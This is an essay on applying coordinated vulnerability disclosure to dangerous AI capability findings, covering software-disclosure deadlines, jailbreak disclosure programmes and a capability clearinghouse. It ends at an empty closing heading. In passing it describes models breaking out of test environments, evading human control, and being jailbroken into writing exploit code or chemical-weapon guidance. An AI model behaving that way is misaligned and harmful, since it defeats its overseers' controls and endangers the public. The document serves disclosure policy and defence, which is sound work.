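# Staged disclosure of dangerous AI capability findings: applying coordinated vulnerability disclosure to a development pause

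## How coordinated vulnerability disclosure works

Staged disclosure means releasing dangerous information in steps, first revealing that someone has found something, then what it is, and finally how it works. The best-developed form is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), which comes from computer security. A person who finds a software flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, then publishes the details once a fix is out or a deadline has passed.

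AI developers have begun to face a similar problem. A developer may pause work on a model because it has evidence that the model can do something dangerous, such as write working attacks on software without help. Publishing the evidence at once may help people who would misuse it, but withholding it leaves everyone else unable to check the reason for the pause. Security researchers have dealt with their own version of this problem for some thirty years, so their practice is a natural starting point. How well it applies to AI depends on who holds the information, who can act on it, and what happens if they don't.

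### One flaw, from discovery to full details

Much of the vocabulary comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a security group at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC has coordinated disclosures since its founding in 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*, and distinguishes five roles. The finder discovers the flaw and the reporter reports it, though these are often the same person, whom most people call the finder. The vendor is whoever made or maintains the product, and can be a large company or a volunteer looking after open-source code. Deployers run the software and have to install the fix. A coordinator is a third party that passes information between the others and helps them agree on timing.

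Suppose a researcher discovers a flaw in a widely used image library that lets an attacker take control of a computer when someone opens a malformed image file. The flaw is called a zero-day because the vendor doesn't know about it yet and has had zero days to fix it. If an attacker finds it too, users have very little defense because no fix exists.

The researcher sends the vendor a private report, often to an email address set up for this purpose. A good report summarizes the flaw, assesses its impact and includes a proof of concept, which is a file or short piece of code that triggers the flaw. An embargo then begins, during which both sides withhold the details from the public.

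The vendor should first reply to the finder's report. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom suggest replying within two to three business days. The vendor then checks that the flaw is real, prioritizes it against other work by the risk to users, and writes a patch. The agencies advise vendors to show the patch to the finder, who is well placed to notice if it doesn't work, and to check the rest of the code for similar mistakes.

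A flaw in an image library is harder to handle because phone makers and browser developers may have built the library into their own products, and each must ship the repair separately. Before anything becomes public, CERT/CC privately gets the patch to these "downstream" vendors where it can, and the vendor or the coordinator assigns the flaw a CVE ID, a permanent number in a public catalogue. When CERT/CC is involved, it also shares a draft of its own notice with the vendor and finder, typically one to two weeks before publication, and asks for comments.

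On the agreed day, the vendor publishes an advisory that tells users what the flaw is, how severe it is and how to get the patch. The finder and the coordinator often publish their own advisories. The vendor or CERT/CC then creates the CVE record, which is the public entry for the flaw's CVE number, and the US National Vulnerability Database also adds an entry. Some vendors prefer to include the fix in a routine update without announcing it. CISA and its partners advise against this because far fewer users install an update when they don't know it fixes a vulnerability.

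Full technical details usually come some weeks after the patch, so that users have time to install it before instructions for an attack are public. The details cover the root cause, how an attacker would reach it, and often the proof of concept. The delay protects users only partly, because attackers study the patch to see what changed. In the experience of Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, attackers quickly work out the full details even when the vendor and finder keep quiet. Defenders seldom have the resources for the same analysis, and the team gives this imbalance as a reason for publishing soon after a fix.

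### What the coordinator and the CVE system do

Many reports go straight from finder to vendor. A coordinator becomes useful when the vendor doesn't answer, when the two sides disagree, or when one flaw affects many companies' products. When a finder submits a report to CERT/CC, analysts there try to verify it and decide whether to take the case. They turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they lack the time. If they accept, they contact the vendor and plan a publication date, typically 45 days after the first attempt at contact. They then help develop and test patches. If the vendor stays silent, they try to warn downstream vendors, send the vendor a reminder, and publish.

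A finder who submits a report to CERT/CC accepts that it has final say over coordination and over what appears on the CERT/CC site. The finder still owns the information and may publish it independently at any time. The embargo therefore depends on cooperation, because CERT/CC cannot stop anyone from publishing.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system has a narrower job. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes it as a standard method of cataloguing publicly known flaws, which dates from 1999 and is managed by the MITRE Corporation. MITRE issues some numbers itself, authorises other organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, to issue numbers for flaws within their own scope, and handles disputes. Many large vendors number the flaws in their own products this way. Separate standards have developed around the catalogue for naming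 the affected products, classifying the underlying type of mistake, and scoring severity.

A CVE number lets everyone confirm that they are talking about the same vulnerability. A hospital's IT department can match the number in an advisory against the software it runs, whichever vendor sent the notice. The vendor, the finder and the coordinator, not the CVE system, remain responsible for testing patches and deciding when to publish.

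### Why there are deadlines

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure grew out of a dispute over whether researchers should publish everything they knew about security flaws. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, tells the history from the side of those who favored full publication. At first, researchers reported flaws privately to software companies, which ignored them. Some companies threatened the researchers with legal action. Researchers then tried announcing that a flaw existed without giving details, and companies dismissed the flaws as "theoretical" until somebody built an attack. Schneier writes that companies began to fix the flaws only when researchers published complete details.

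CERT/CC took a middle position in October 2000. It announced on Bugtraq, a mailing list where researchers discussed flaws, that it would disclose every flaw reported to it 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). Government Technology reported that CERT/CC would still not publish exploits, the code that shows how to carry out an attack. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still gives the reasoning for the deadline. Forty-five days is already tough for a large organisation, and a shorter deadline wouldn't realistically help. But if nobody offers a responsible route to publication, people who find flaws often feel that they have no choice except to go public to make the vendor act.

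Neither side of the disclosure debate was satisfied. A year later Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the open publication of flaws "information anarchy" and argued that everyone would be safer if researchers kept the details to themselves. Schneier replied in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001) that Microsoft was leading a campaign to restrict the flow of information.

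The case for immediate full disclosure is stronger than it may look to an outsider. Schneier argues that secrecy protects users only if attackers can't find the flaw on their own and the vendor will spend money to fix a flaw that nobody knows about. He thinks both assumptions are false. The second fails because most of the harm from a flaw falls on users, so an unpublicised flaw costs the vendor little, and a sensible vendor treats it as a public relations problem. Publicity makes the flaw expensive for the vendor. Disclosure also helps users directly, because they can judge their own risk and decide whether to keep using the product.

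Schneier accepts that, with full disclosure, attackers who didn't know of a flaw learn of it on the same day as everyone else. He even calls giving vendors a private head start a good idea, but argues that it works only as long as full disclosure remains a threat. A finder who promises never to publish without the vendor's consent removes the vendor's reason to hurry.

Google Project Zero's experience supports him. Its researchers had worked for more than a decade under a model in which the vendor set the disclosure date, and they report that many fixes took over six months and some never came. (They call only that model "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", but the term commonly includes disclosure with deadlines too.) They also think that attackers find or buy the same flaws as defensive researchers often enough to matter, though they concede that they can't be sure in a given case. Much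 of the disagreement depends on how often this happens. If attackers almost never came across the same flaw, a long embargo would do users little harm.

One objection to a deadline is that publishing an unfixed flaw endangers the people the deadline is meant to protect. Project Zero argues that the short-term effect on attackers is roughly neutral, because its reports usually describe one link in a chain of several flaws, and an attacker with the skill to build the rest could generally find another way in. The team also bases this claim on the fact that it discloses only a handful of flaws unfixed and patches usually follow soon after. The argument would be much weaker for a finder whose reports contained complete, working attacks, or for flaws that vendors mostly failed to fix in time.

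Deadlines have since become common, and governments have written coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) into law and guidance. Cattell and colleagues list rules for US civilian agencies and many federal IT contractors, guidance for medical device makers, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires software manufacturers to adopt a CVD process.

### The rules and their numbers

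A recent example is *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which Anthropic last updated in March 2026. It covers flaws that Anthropic, an AI company, finds in other people's software using its Claude models. By default, Anthropic aims to share details with defenders after 90 days or when a patch comes out, whichever is sooner. If the vendor is making progress as day 90 approaches, Anthropic may grant 14 more days on request. For critical flaws that attackers are already using, the target is 7 days, with a possible 7-day extension. If a vendor hasn't responded within 30 days, Anthropic aims to take the matter to an outside coordinator, and the original deadline doesn't change.

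Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch is available before it publishes full technical details. It may shorten the wait if the details have leaked or if defenders need them to stop an attack, and lengthen it if the patch is unusually hard to install. CERT/CC also uses a 45-day period, but counts from the date of the report and publishes with or without a patch.

Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* has a similar structure with somewhat different deadlines. The vendor has 90 days to release a patch. If it does, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the patch, and if it doesn't, Project Zero publishes them on day 90. A vendor that can promise a patch by day 104 may get a grace period, in which case Project Zero publishes on day 120. Since July 2025, in a trial that Willis (2025) announced, the team has also given early public notice that it has reported a vulnerability.

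| | Anthropic | Google Project Zero | CERT/CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default deadline | 90 days | 90 days | 45 days |
| Extension | 14 days, if the vendor is making progress | 14 days, if a patch will arrive within them | Negotiable |
| Flaw already under attack | 7 days, possibly 7 more | 7 days, possibly 3 more | May publish early; no fixed number |
| Vendor does not respond | To a coordinator after 30 days; publication at the deadline | Publication at the deadline | Warning to downstream vendors, a reminder, then publication |
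| Full details after a patch | About 45 days | 30 days | No fixed interval |

If a vendor patched the image library on day 47, Project Zero would publish the details on day 77 and Anthropic, on its usual timing, on about day 92. If the patch came on day 83, they would publish on day 113 and about day 128, respectively. In both cases, CERT/CC would by default publish its notice on day 45, before the patch, though it negotiates other dates with vendors when it sees reason to.

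Anthropic and Google Project Zero differ more in how firmly they bind themselves. Anthropic describes what it "aims" to do or "may" do, and reserves the right to adjust deadlines in extenuating circumstances, with an explanation. Because AI tools find flaws faster than some maintainers can handle them, it also tries to agree on a pace before sending a project large numbers of reports. Google Project Zero has kept a public count of its exceptions, which lists 10 extensions in 2,103 cases. The longest, at 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor design.

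By contrast, under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI commits to no strict publication timeline and will usually wait for the vendor's explicit consent before disclosing publicly. Exceptions include active attacks and vendors that fail to act with diligence. A vendor that receives a report therefore can't tell in advance when its delay will become public. If Schneier is right about where the pressure on vendors comes from, they should patch more slowly under this policy.

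### Whether the threat works

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) estimated how public disclosure changes the time a vendor takes to release a patch. They used records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the security site that hosted Bugtraq. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones, and both patched severe flaws faster. The work later appeared in a journal as *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010).

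That is a large effect, but there are reasons to be careful with it. The data are old. Shape of Code (2016), a blog that re-plotted them, dates them to 2001 to 2003, when regular security updates were much less common. The blog also questions whether a simple plot of the data supports the popular belief that publicity speeds vendors up. Such a plot can mislead because the flaws made public were not chosen at random. If finders tend to keep the worst flaws private, and vendors fix the worst flaws faster, then private reports will look fast because of severity rather than privacy. Arora and colleagues estimated the effect of severity, which deals with part of the problem, but this doesn't account for other reasons finders published some flaws and not others.

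The study also measures what happens after a flaw becomes public, whereas any effect a deadline has on the vendor comes while the flaw is still secret. Theory is more relevant to that earlier stage. Arora, Telang and Xu, in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, model a planner who acts in the public interest and sets a protected period in which the vendor can prepare a patch before disclosure. The length of the period indirectly affects how fast the patch comes and how good it is, so a body such as CERT/CC can use it to influence the vendor and reduce the total cost to society. A very short period leaves users exposed with no patch to install, and a very long one removes the pressure on the vendor to produce one.

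The best evidence on the effect of deadlines themselves is probably Google Project Zero's own record. Between February 2015, when it introduced the grace period, and July 2025, it counted 1,927 flaws under the 90-day rule. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days. Of the 298 still open, vendors fixed 238, or four-fifths, within the 14-day grace period, and the team disclosed the other 60 with no patch available. This strongly suggests that vendors were timing their fixes to the deadline. Some of the pattern is due to selection, since the team grants the extension only to vendors who commit to a fix within it, and there is no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline. Project Zero also reports that one vendor's response time on the same product improved by 40% over seven years, but other things will have changed at that company during that time too.

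Pressure is only part of the explanation. Arora and colleagues also found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. They suggest that CERT/CC communicated better with vendors and that its analysis helped them fix the flaws.

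## Whether an AI capability finding has a fix to wait for

An embargo on a software flaw gives the vendor time to write a patch. An AI developer that withholds evidence about a model needs a comparable reason to wait, which means someone must be using the time to make the evidence safer to publish. For some findings it is obvious who would do this and how, but for others it is hard to say what would count as a patch.

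### Five kinds of finding

| Finding | Example | What would count as fixed | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw that a model discovered | A model finds a memory error in a web browser | A patch exists and most users have installed it | The browser's vendor, then its users |
| Way past a model's safeguards (a "jailbreak") | A prompt gets a model to write malware it should refuse to write | The technique no longer works, and variants are narrow or expensive to find | The model's developer, and any other developer whose models have the same weakness |
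| Gap in someone else's defences | A cloned voice passes for a chief executive on the phone | The organisation repairs the check that AI defeats, or stops relying on it | Whoever runs the defence; the AI developer can only warn them |
| General dangerous capability | A model writes working attacks on software unaided | No single fix; the hazard falls as people repair exposed systems and build safeguards | Many parties, with nobody in charge of them all |
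| Misbehaviour by the model itself | A model breaks out of its test environment | The developer has found the cause and retrained or contained the model, and the behaviour doesn't come back | The developer |

When a model finds a software flaw, the ordinary procedure applies, with the AI developer as finder and the maker of the software as vendor. Misbehaviour fits the table less neatly, because the developer can retrain the model but can't easily show that the behaviour has gone. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. It gives the example of a system that supplied bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw that researchers discovered only after the system's release.

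One test can also produce several kinds of evidence. Suppose a developer asks a new model to break into a copy of a company's network, and it succeeds. The log might contain two unpatched flaws in a commercial product, the prompt that got the model past its usual refusals, and a demonstration that the model can carry out a long attack without help. The vendor can probably patch the flaws within three months, and the developer may be able to block the prompt within weeks, but nobody can patch the model's ability to carry out the attack. If the developer puts the whole log under one embargo, it will withhold some findings for too long or release some too early.

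### Shevlane and Dafoe's objection to the software analogy

AI developers were borrowing from software disclosure by February 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text. OpenAI called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". OpenAI's critics cited the same precedent. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, and one of them pointed out that software embargoes often last only about a month, while OpenAI was waiting several months. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, cited information security research to justify releasing his team's model immediately.

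Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, think the debate over publishing AI research has borrowed too freely from computer security. They ask whether a piece of knowledge helps people who want to misuse it more than it helps people trying to stop them. Knowledge of a software flaw often favours defenders, at least once the vendor has had time to patch it. They tentatively argue that the same can't be assumed of AI research, and that publication will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. They were considering papers, code and trained models rather than safety test results, so their analysis needs some adapting to apply to capability findings.

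The first question is whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway. If they would, publishing it does little extra harm. This is often true of software flaws, because there is a constant supply of them and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. It is probably true of many jailbreaks too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, which work across a wide variety of harmful requests, in two of four leading models. The research combined simple techniques that were already public. A gap in outside defences may be obvious, as with cloned voices, or visible only to a specialist. Few attackers could build a model with a dangerous general capability themselves, though another developer might build one for them. Attackers mostly would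 not be looking for misbehaviour by a model.

Shevlane and Dafoe rule out one version of this argument, that another research group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make, because otherwise each group can use the others as an excuse to publish. That seems right for setting a general norm but less convincing for deciding when to end a particular embargo, since withholding a finding protects nobody once a competitor has published it.

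Attackers must also be able to use what they learn. The people who gain most from a publication are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Ready-made exploit code and jailbreak prompts that anyone with an account can paste in widen the zone to include people with almost no skill. Exploiting a gap in outside defences may take anything from a cheap voice-cloning tool to a well-equipped laboratory. A report that a model succeeded at most of its test attacks gives an attacker nothing to run. The method used to elicit the capability may be more useful to an attacker, and *The Singapore Consensus* singles out methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities as possibly too sensitive to share. A record of a model's misbehaviour rarely helps an attacker unless it shows how the model got out of its test environment, in which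 case it also reveals an ordinary software flaw.

A warning's value to defenders depends on whether they learn anything new from it. It helps most when there are many hidden weaknesses and defenders don't know which one matters, as with software flaws, jailbreaks and the less obvious gaps in outside defences. It is redundant when there is a single, obvious way to misuse a technology. A general capability is somewhere in between. Security teams already expect AI models to get better at hacking, but they may not know that one has just passed an important threshold. Other developers could learn a good deal from a report of misbehaviour if they train their own models in similar ways.

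The next factor is how many more people would work on a solution if they knew of the problem, since an embargo keeps them from helping. Only the vendor can patch a closed-source product, so excluding everyone else loses little help. Secrecy about a jailbreak excludes some outside researchers who work on safeguards, but the developer can do most of the urgent work. A gap in outside defences may concern a few suppliers, who can all be told in confidence, or it may concern every company that has a telephone. For a general capability, an embargo excludes most of the people who would have to act. When the finding is that a model misbehaves, an embargo keeps outside researchers from helping to explain why.

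To judge whether an effective defence exists, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether the weakness is basic to the system or superficial, whether anyone can detect the attack, and whether the attack would overwhelm any defence. A patch usually removes a software flaw completely, but there is still no vaccine for HIV, and the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Attacks that use AI often exploit ordinary social habits. When criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, they exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and hard to give up.

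Detection is also difficult. Grover's developers, whose model wrote fake news articles, filtered out the articles that their detector caught and found that the rest were harder to detect. Defences against jailbreaks and against a general capability are partial. A developer may be able to contain misbehaviour before understanding its cause.

Finally, a fix has to reach everyone who needs it. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, one building at a time. Some AI fixes are easier to distribute. A developer that hosts its own model can change the safeguards for all users at once, without persuading anyone to install a patch, and it can retrain a misbehaving model before anyone else uses it. It loses this advantage if it has released the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained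 model, because it can't update copies that people have already downloaded. Repairs to defences outside the model may have to reach every bank or household, or, for a general hacking capability, almost everyone who runs software.

These factors help decide whether to publish, while an embargo determines when. If no defence is possible, publishing is less useful to defenders, but waiting doesn't help them either. The developer should publish a version without the dangerous details, or withhold those details indefinitely and say so. An embargo with an end date makes sense only if the balance will shift before that date.

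### What a developer could do with the time

Things other than a patch may be worth waiting for. During the delay, people can repair the systems that a general capability threatens, the developer can build safeguards, and defenders who have been warned can prepare. Shevlane and Dafoe themselves allow for this, suggesting that researchers could make a release favour defence by preparing defensive tools and publishing those first.

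Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks gives an example of how a hazard can fall while the model stays the same. In the example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a critical flaw in very widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. The same output rates zero today because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it.

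Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives an example of what developers do with preparation time. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model with strong hacking skills. Anthropic released Fable 5 generally with strong safeguards, and released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. This is the company's own account, but it shows that developers can do useful work even when nobody can remove the capability.

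The reply fails where no good defence exists, as with some pathogens. It is also hard to define when the work is finished, because making the world's software secure, unlike patching 40 specific flaws in a vendor's product, has no end point. A developer could avoid this problem by tying the embargo to a list, such as the flaws the model found during testing, but the general capability would remain a hazard after every flaw on the list was fixed.

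Safeguards on one company's model also do nothing about other companies' models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, reports that a US government evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with openly available weights, about eight months behind the leading closed models on hacking tasks. If that gap is typical, other developers will rediscover a capability before a long embargo ends, whatever the first developer does.

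It is also difficult to warn defenders about a finding while keeping it secret from them. A private warning can reach a few dozen large organisations, but a hospital or a small business will hear only a public one. The useful part of the warning is often the general statement that attacks of a certain type are about to become cheaper to carry out, which gives attackers little they can use. This is a reason to publish the general statement early and withhold only the details.

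Much of the case for delay also confuses restricting the model with withholding the evidence. If the danger comes from people using the model, restricting the model reduces the danger, and keeping the test results secret adds little. The time needed for repairs is a reason to delay a model's release, but it is a reason to delay a report only if the report contains something that an attacker could use without the model, such as a working exploit, or that would help an attacker get the same behaviour out of a model already available. For a general capability, this may apply to only a few pages of the evidence.

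### Coordinated flaw disclosure

Some researchers have tried to adapt the disclosure process to AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that vulnerabilities in machine-learning models are often harder to identify precisely than ordinary software vulnerabilities, but can be easy to exploit. For example, everyone expects a spam filter to make some mistakes, so one misclassified email doesn't mean the filter is broken, but a simple method for getting any email past it is a real problem.

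Cattell and colleagues propose "coordinated flaw disclosure", which defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. The developer has to state both in a model card, a public document describing the model's purpose and known limits. Someone who finds a problem submits a sample of inputs and outputs and argues that they contradict the card. The developer checks the sample and accepts the report or rejects it, possibly because the sample is too small or biased. The reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at the developer's confidential data. Software would rerun the samples to check whether a problem exists and whether it has come back in a later version. If enough people start using a model for something its card doesn't mention, the developer has to expand the card to cover that use.

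Organisers tried part of the idea at DEF CON 32, a hacking conference. *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security* describes how they paid bounties for reports, backed by a set of test cases, that a model had violated its model card.

The proposal suits biased outputs and unreliable safeguards better than dangerous capabilities. Under the proposal, a flaw has to contradict what the developer said about the model. If a developer advertises a model as excellent at programming, the model doesn't contradict its model card by writing an exploit, unless the developer has promised that it can't or won't. Cattell and colleagues also let developers exclude known problems that they can't or don't intend to resolve within a year. This keeps the system from filling up with complaints that nobody can act on, but it could also exclude the findings that most worry people outside the company.

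Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, use a broader definition that includes violations of implicit safety policies, so it would cover reports of dangerous capabilities. They surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI problems and found that 8 shared reports across organisations and 3 allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Their own tool produces one standard report and can send it to several developers and to coordinators such as CERT/CC. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a similar system, in which companies and agencies subscribe to reports about the models or risks that concern them, because a failure in one model often appears in others. Both systems would help reports reach the right people, but neither would provide a fix for a problem that has none.

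Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* describes a pilot in which the company and other AI developers tell each other about significant risks and ways to mitigate them. This sharing is closer to what a general capability requires, since a competitor can use the warning to test its own model before release.

### Whether developers can fix jailbreaks

Jailbreaks are the nearest thing in AI to an ordinary software flaw, but companies disagree about whether they belong in a disclosure programme. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. It found that 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI problems in their policies. Companies that don't mention AI problems may still accept reports of them. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has for example fixed AI vulnerabilities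 that its policy doesn't mention.

Policies that addressed AI put problems resembling traditional security flaws in scope much more often than other problems. All 9 mentions of unauthorised access to data put it in scope, as did 10 of 14 mentions of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. Only 3 of 11 mentions of jailbreaks did so, and 1 of 7 mentions of hallucination, in which a model makes things up. These counts are small and reflect what companies wrote rather than what they did. In explaining exclusions, seven companies said that the behaviour was expected, and eight said that nobody had shown enough impact. Two said that they couldn't patch the problem, including OpenAI, which wrote that such issues "cannot be fixed directly". Google said that fully mitigating jailbreaks might be "completely infeasible".

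Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree. They say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, and that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the large developers, so he has relevant experience and also some stake in a larger role for outside testers.

The Fable 5 case of June 2026 supports both sides to some extent. According to Anthropic, Amazon researchers bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. On 12 June, after learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and responses. It blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also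 interrupted harmless programming work more often. In the same document, Anthropic calls it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and says that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch.

A developer can often fix a particular jailbreak, sometimes in weeks, even if it can't prevent jailbreaking in general. That is enough to justify an embargo on the particular technique, provided "fixed" is defined realistically. In a separate post about access to the models, Anthropic says it aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to monitor use so that it can shut down those that succeed. Its draft severity scale also allows for jailbreaks that have no near-term mitigation because they exploit a fundamental capability, and a fixed 90-day deadline would suit those badly.

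Many of the arrangements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe never end, so they are not embargoes. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that it has already resolved. Its newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more like standard coordinated disclosure. Anyone can take part without signing an agreement, publish after settling the timing with Anthropic, and report the same technique to other companies.

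Barton-Cooper and Gleave want that to be the normal arrangement. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, give them a limited period to fix the problem, and then help the finder publish. It would also publish how long each fix took. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute also support disclosure programmes for ways to bypass safeguards.

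A finding that exposes a gap in outside defences can also have a fix to wait for, if a few organisations can close the gap. In the Paraphrase Project, for example, researchers found that AI-redesigned toxins could get past the software that screens DNA orders, and the makers of that software could update it.

### Hazardous evidence and embarrassing evidence

An embargo on a software flaw spares the vendor some embarrassment as a side effect. An AI developer often makes the very finding that reflects badly on it, so it is easier for the developer to cite safety when it is really protecting its reputation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for hazardous information can become a cover for "selective opacity". It proposes that a named committee state, for each restriction, who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm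 is, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, how much to release, and when to reconsider.

Evidence is hazardous here if publishing it would make an identifiable group better able to cause harm. It is merely embarrassing if publication would mainly affect the developer's reputation, share price or legal position. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention legal scholars' concern that fear of lawsuits deters developers from documenting risks, since the record could later help someone prove negligence. That fear may be a strong motive for silence, but it doesn't justify an embargo, because delaying the release of evidence that is only legally damaging doesn't make anyone safer.

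One practical check is whether attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic found that every other model it tried could produce the attack demonstration in the Amazon report, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Publishing the demonstration would therefore have given attackers little new capability, although the identity of any unpatched flaw in the report would still be sensitive.

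Many findings contain both hazardous evidence and evidence that is safe to publish. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The prompt and the guidance are clearly hazardous, but the date of the report and the lack of a response can safely be published immediately. Most records of a model's misbehaviour are also safe to publish once the developer has removed any escape route that still works.

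Removing the hazardous parts takes effort, and a developer may prefer to publish nothing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses what outside assessors should publish about a developer, accepts that publishing nothing carries the least risk of exposing a vulnerability. But silence leaves the public unable to judge whether the developer dealt with the problem. One of the paper's alternatives lets the developer block publication of the findings but requires it to disclose that the assessment took place, when it happened and what it was for.

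## Choosing who sees the evidence while it is withheld

Someone who finds a software flaw usually has one vendor to notify, but a capability finding may concern water companies, banks, rival AI developers and several parts of government, most of which the developer has never dealt with. The developer has to decide whom to tell, how much to tell each, and who will keep track of what each has been told.

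### The 2024 proposal for a capability clearinghouse

O'Brien and co-authors worked out a detailed answer, called Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities, in June 2024 after interviewing 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. A capability is "dual-use" here if it poses a serious risk to security or public safety but may also help people defend themselves. Their examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control. They borrowed the roles of finder and coordinator from software disclosure, but replaced the vendor with a wider group of "defenders".

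The process starts with a finder, who is usually the developer but can also be a testing organisation the developer has hired, a government tester or an independent researcher. O'Brien and co-authors wanted Congress to make reporting compulsory for developers of the most advanced models, penalise those that fail to report, and legally protect employees who go to the government themselves.

The finder reports to a clearinghouse, preferably inside the US government. The report names the developer and the model, says how sensitive the information is, lists every dangerous-capability test with its results, and describes the safeguards and the computing power used in training. It leaves out the model's architecture, training data, and training and fine-tuning methods, because these are trade secrets that a thief could use to build a competing system. Omitting them is a sensible way to limit the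 damage from a leak, but if the capability appeared only after special fine-tuning, nobody can reproduce the result without knowing how the developer did it.

Staff at the clearinghouse then check what kind of danger the report describes and how urgent it is. O'Brien and co-authors suggest copying CISA's method for software flaws, which assigns each flaw an action, such as "track", "attend" or "act", instead of a numerical score. The action would depend on factors such as how many people the capability could harm and how easily someone could exploit it.

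The clearinghouse would then pass the report to a standing group for that type of danger. The health department would lead on biological weapons, CISA on hacking and the National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear weapons. The clearinghouse itself would handle models that act autonomously, because no existing agency clearly has that job. The groups, which would include companies and outside experts, would check the finding, warn others and organise the response. A threat to hundreds of lives would go to the president and the National Security Council. O'Brien and co-authors estimated that the clearinghouse would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, mostly from five to ten companies.

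### An imagined finding

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model on copies of the computer networks that run water treatment plants. In 7 of 10 attempts, the model gets from an ordinary office computer to the pump controls without human help. Three of the successful attempts exploit a previously unknown flaw in one manufacturer's controller, and the other four exploit common mistakes in how the networks are set up. The developer stops work on the model and reports the result.

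The clearinghouse classifies the report as a hacking capability, marks it "act" and sends it to the group that CISA leads. CISA asks government testers to repeat some of the runs. If they get similar results, the group might divide the information like this:

| Recipient | What it learns | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Government testers | The full logs, with access to the model | Confirm the result |
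| Controller's manufacturer | The unknown flaw and a proof of concept | Write a patch |
| Other leading AI developers | The type of test and the success rate | Test their own models and strengthen safeguards |
| Water companies | The common network mistakes and how to correct them | Separate office computers from plant controls |
| Cloud computing providers | Signs that someone is attempting such an attack | Watch for it and cut off the attacker |

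Only the government testers need the whole file. The water companies can do most of their work without knowing that an AI model prompted the warning.

O'Brien and co-authors want defenders to have as much time as possible before the public learns of the capability, but they set no date for publication. They recognise that the approach works only while attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it.

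### What the US government built instead

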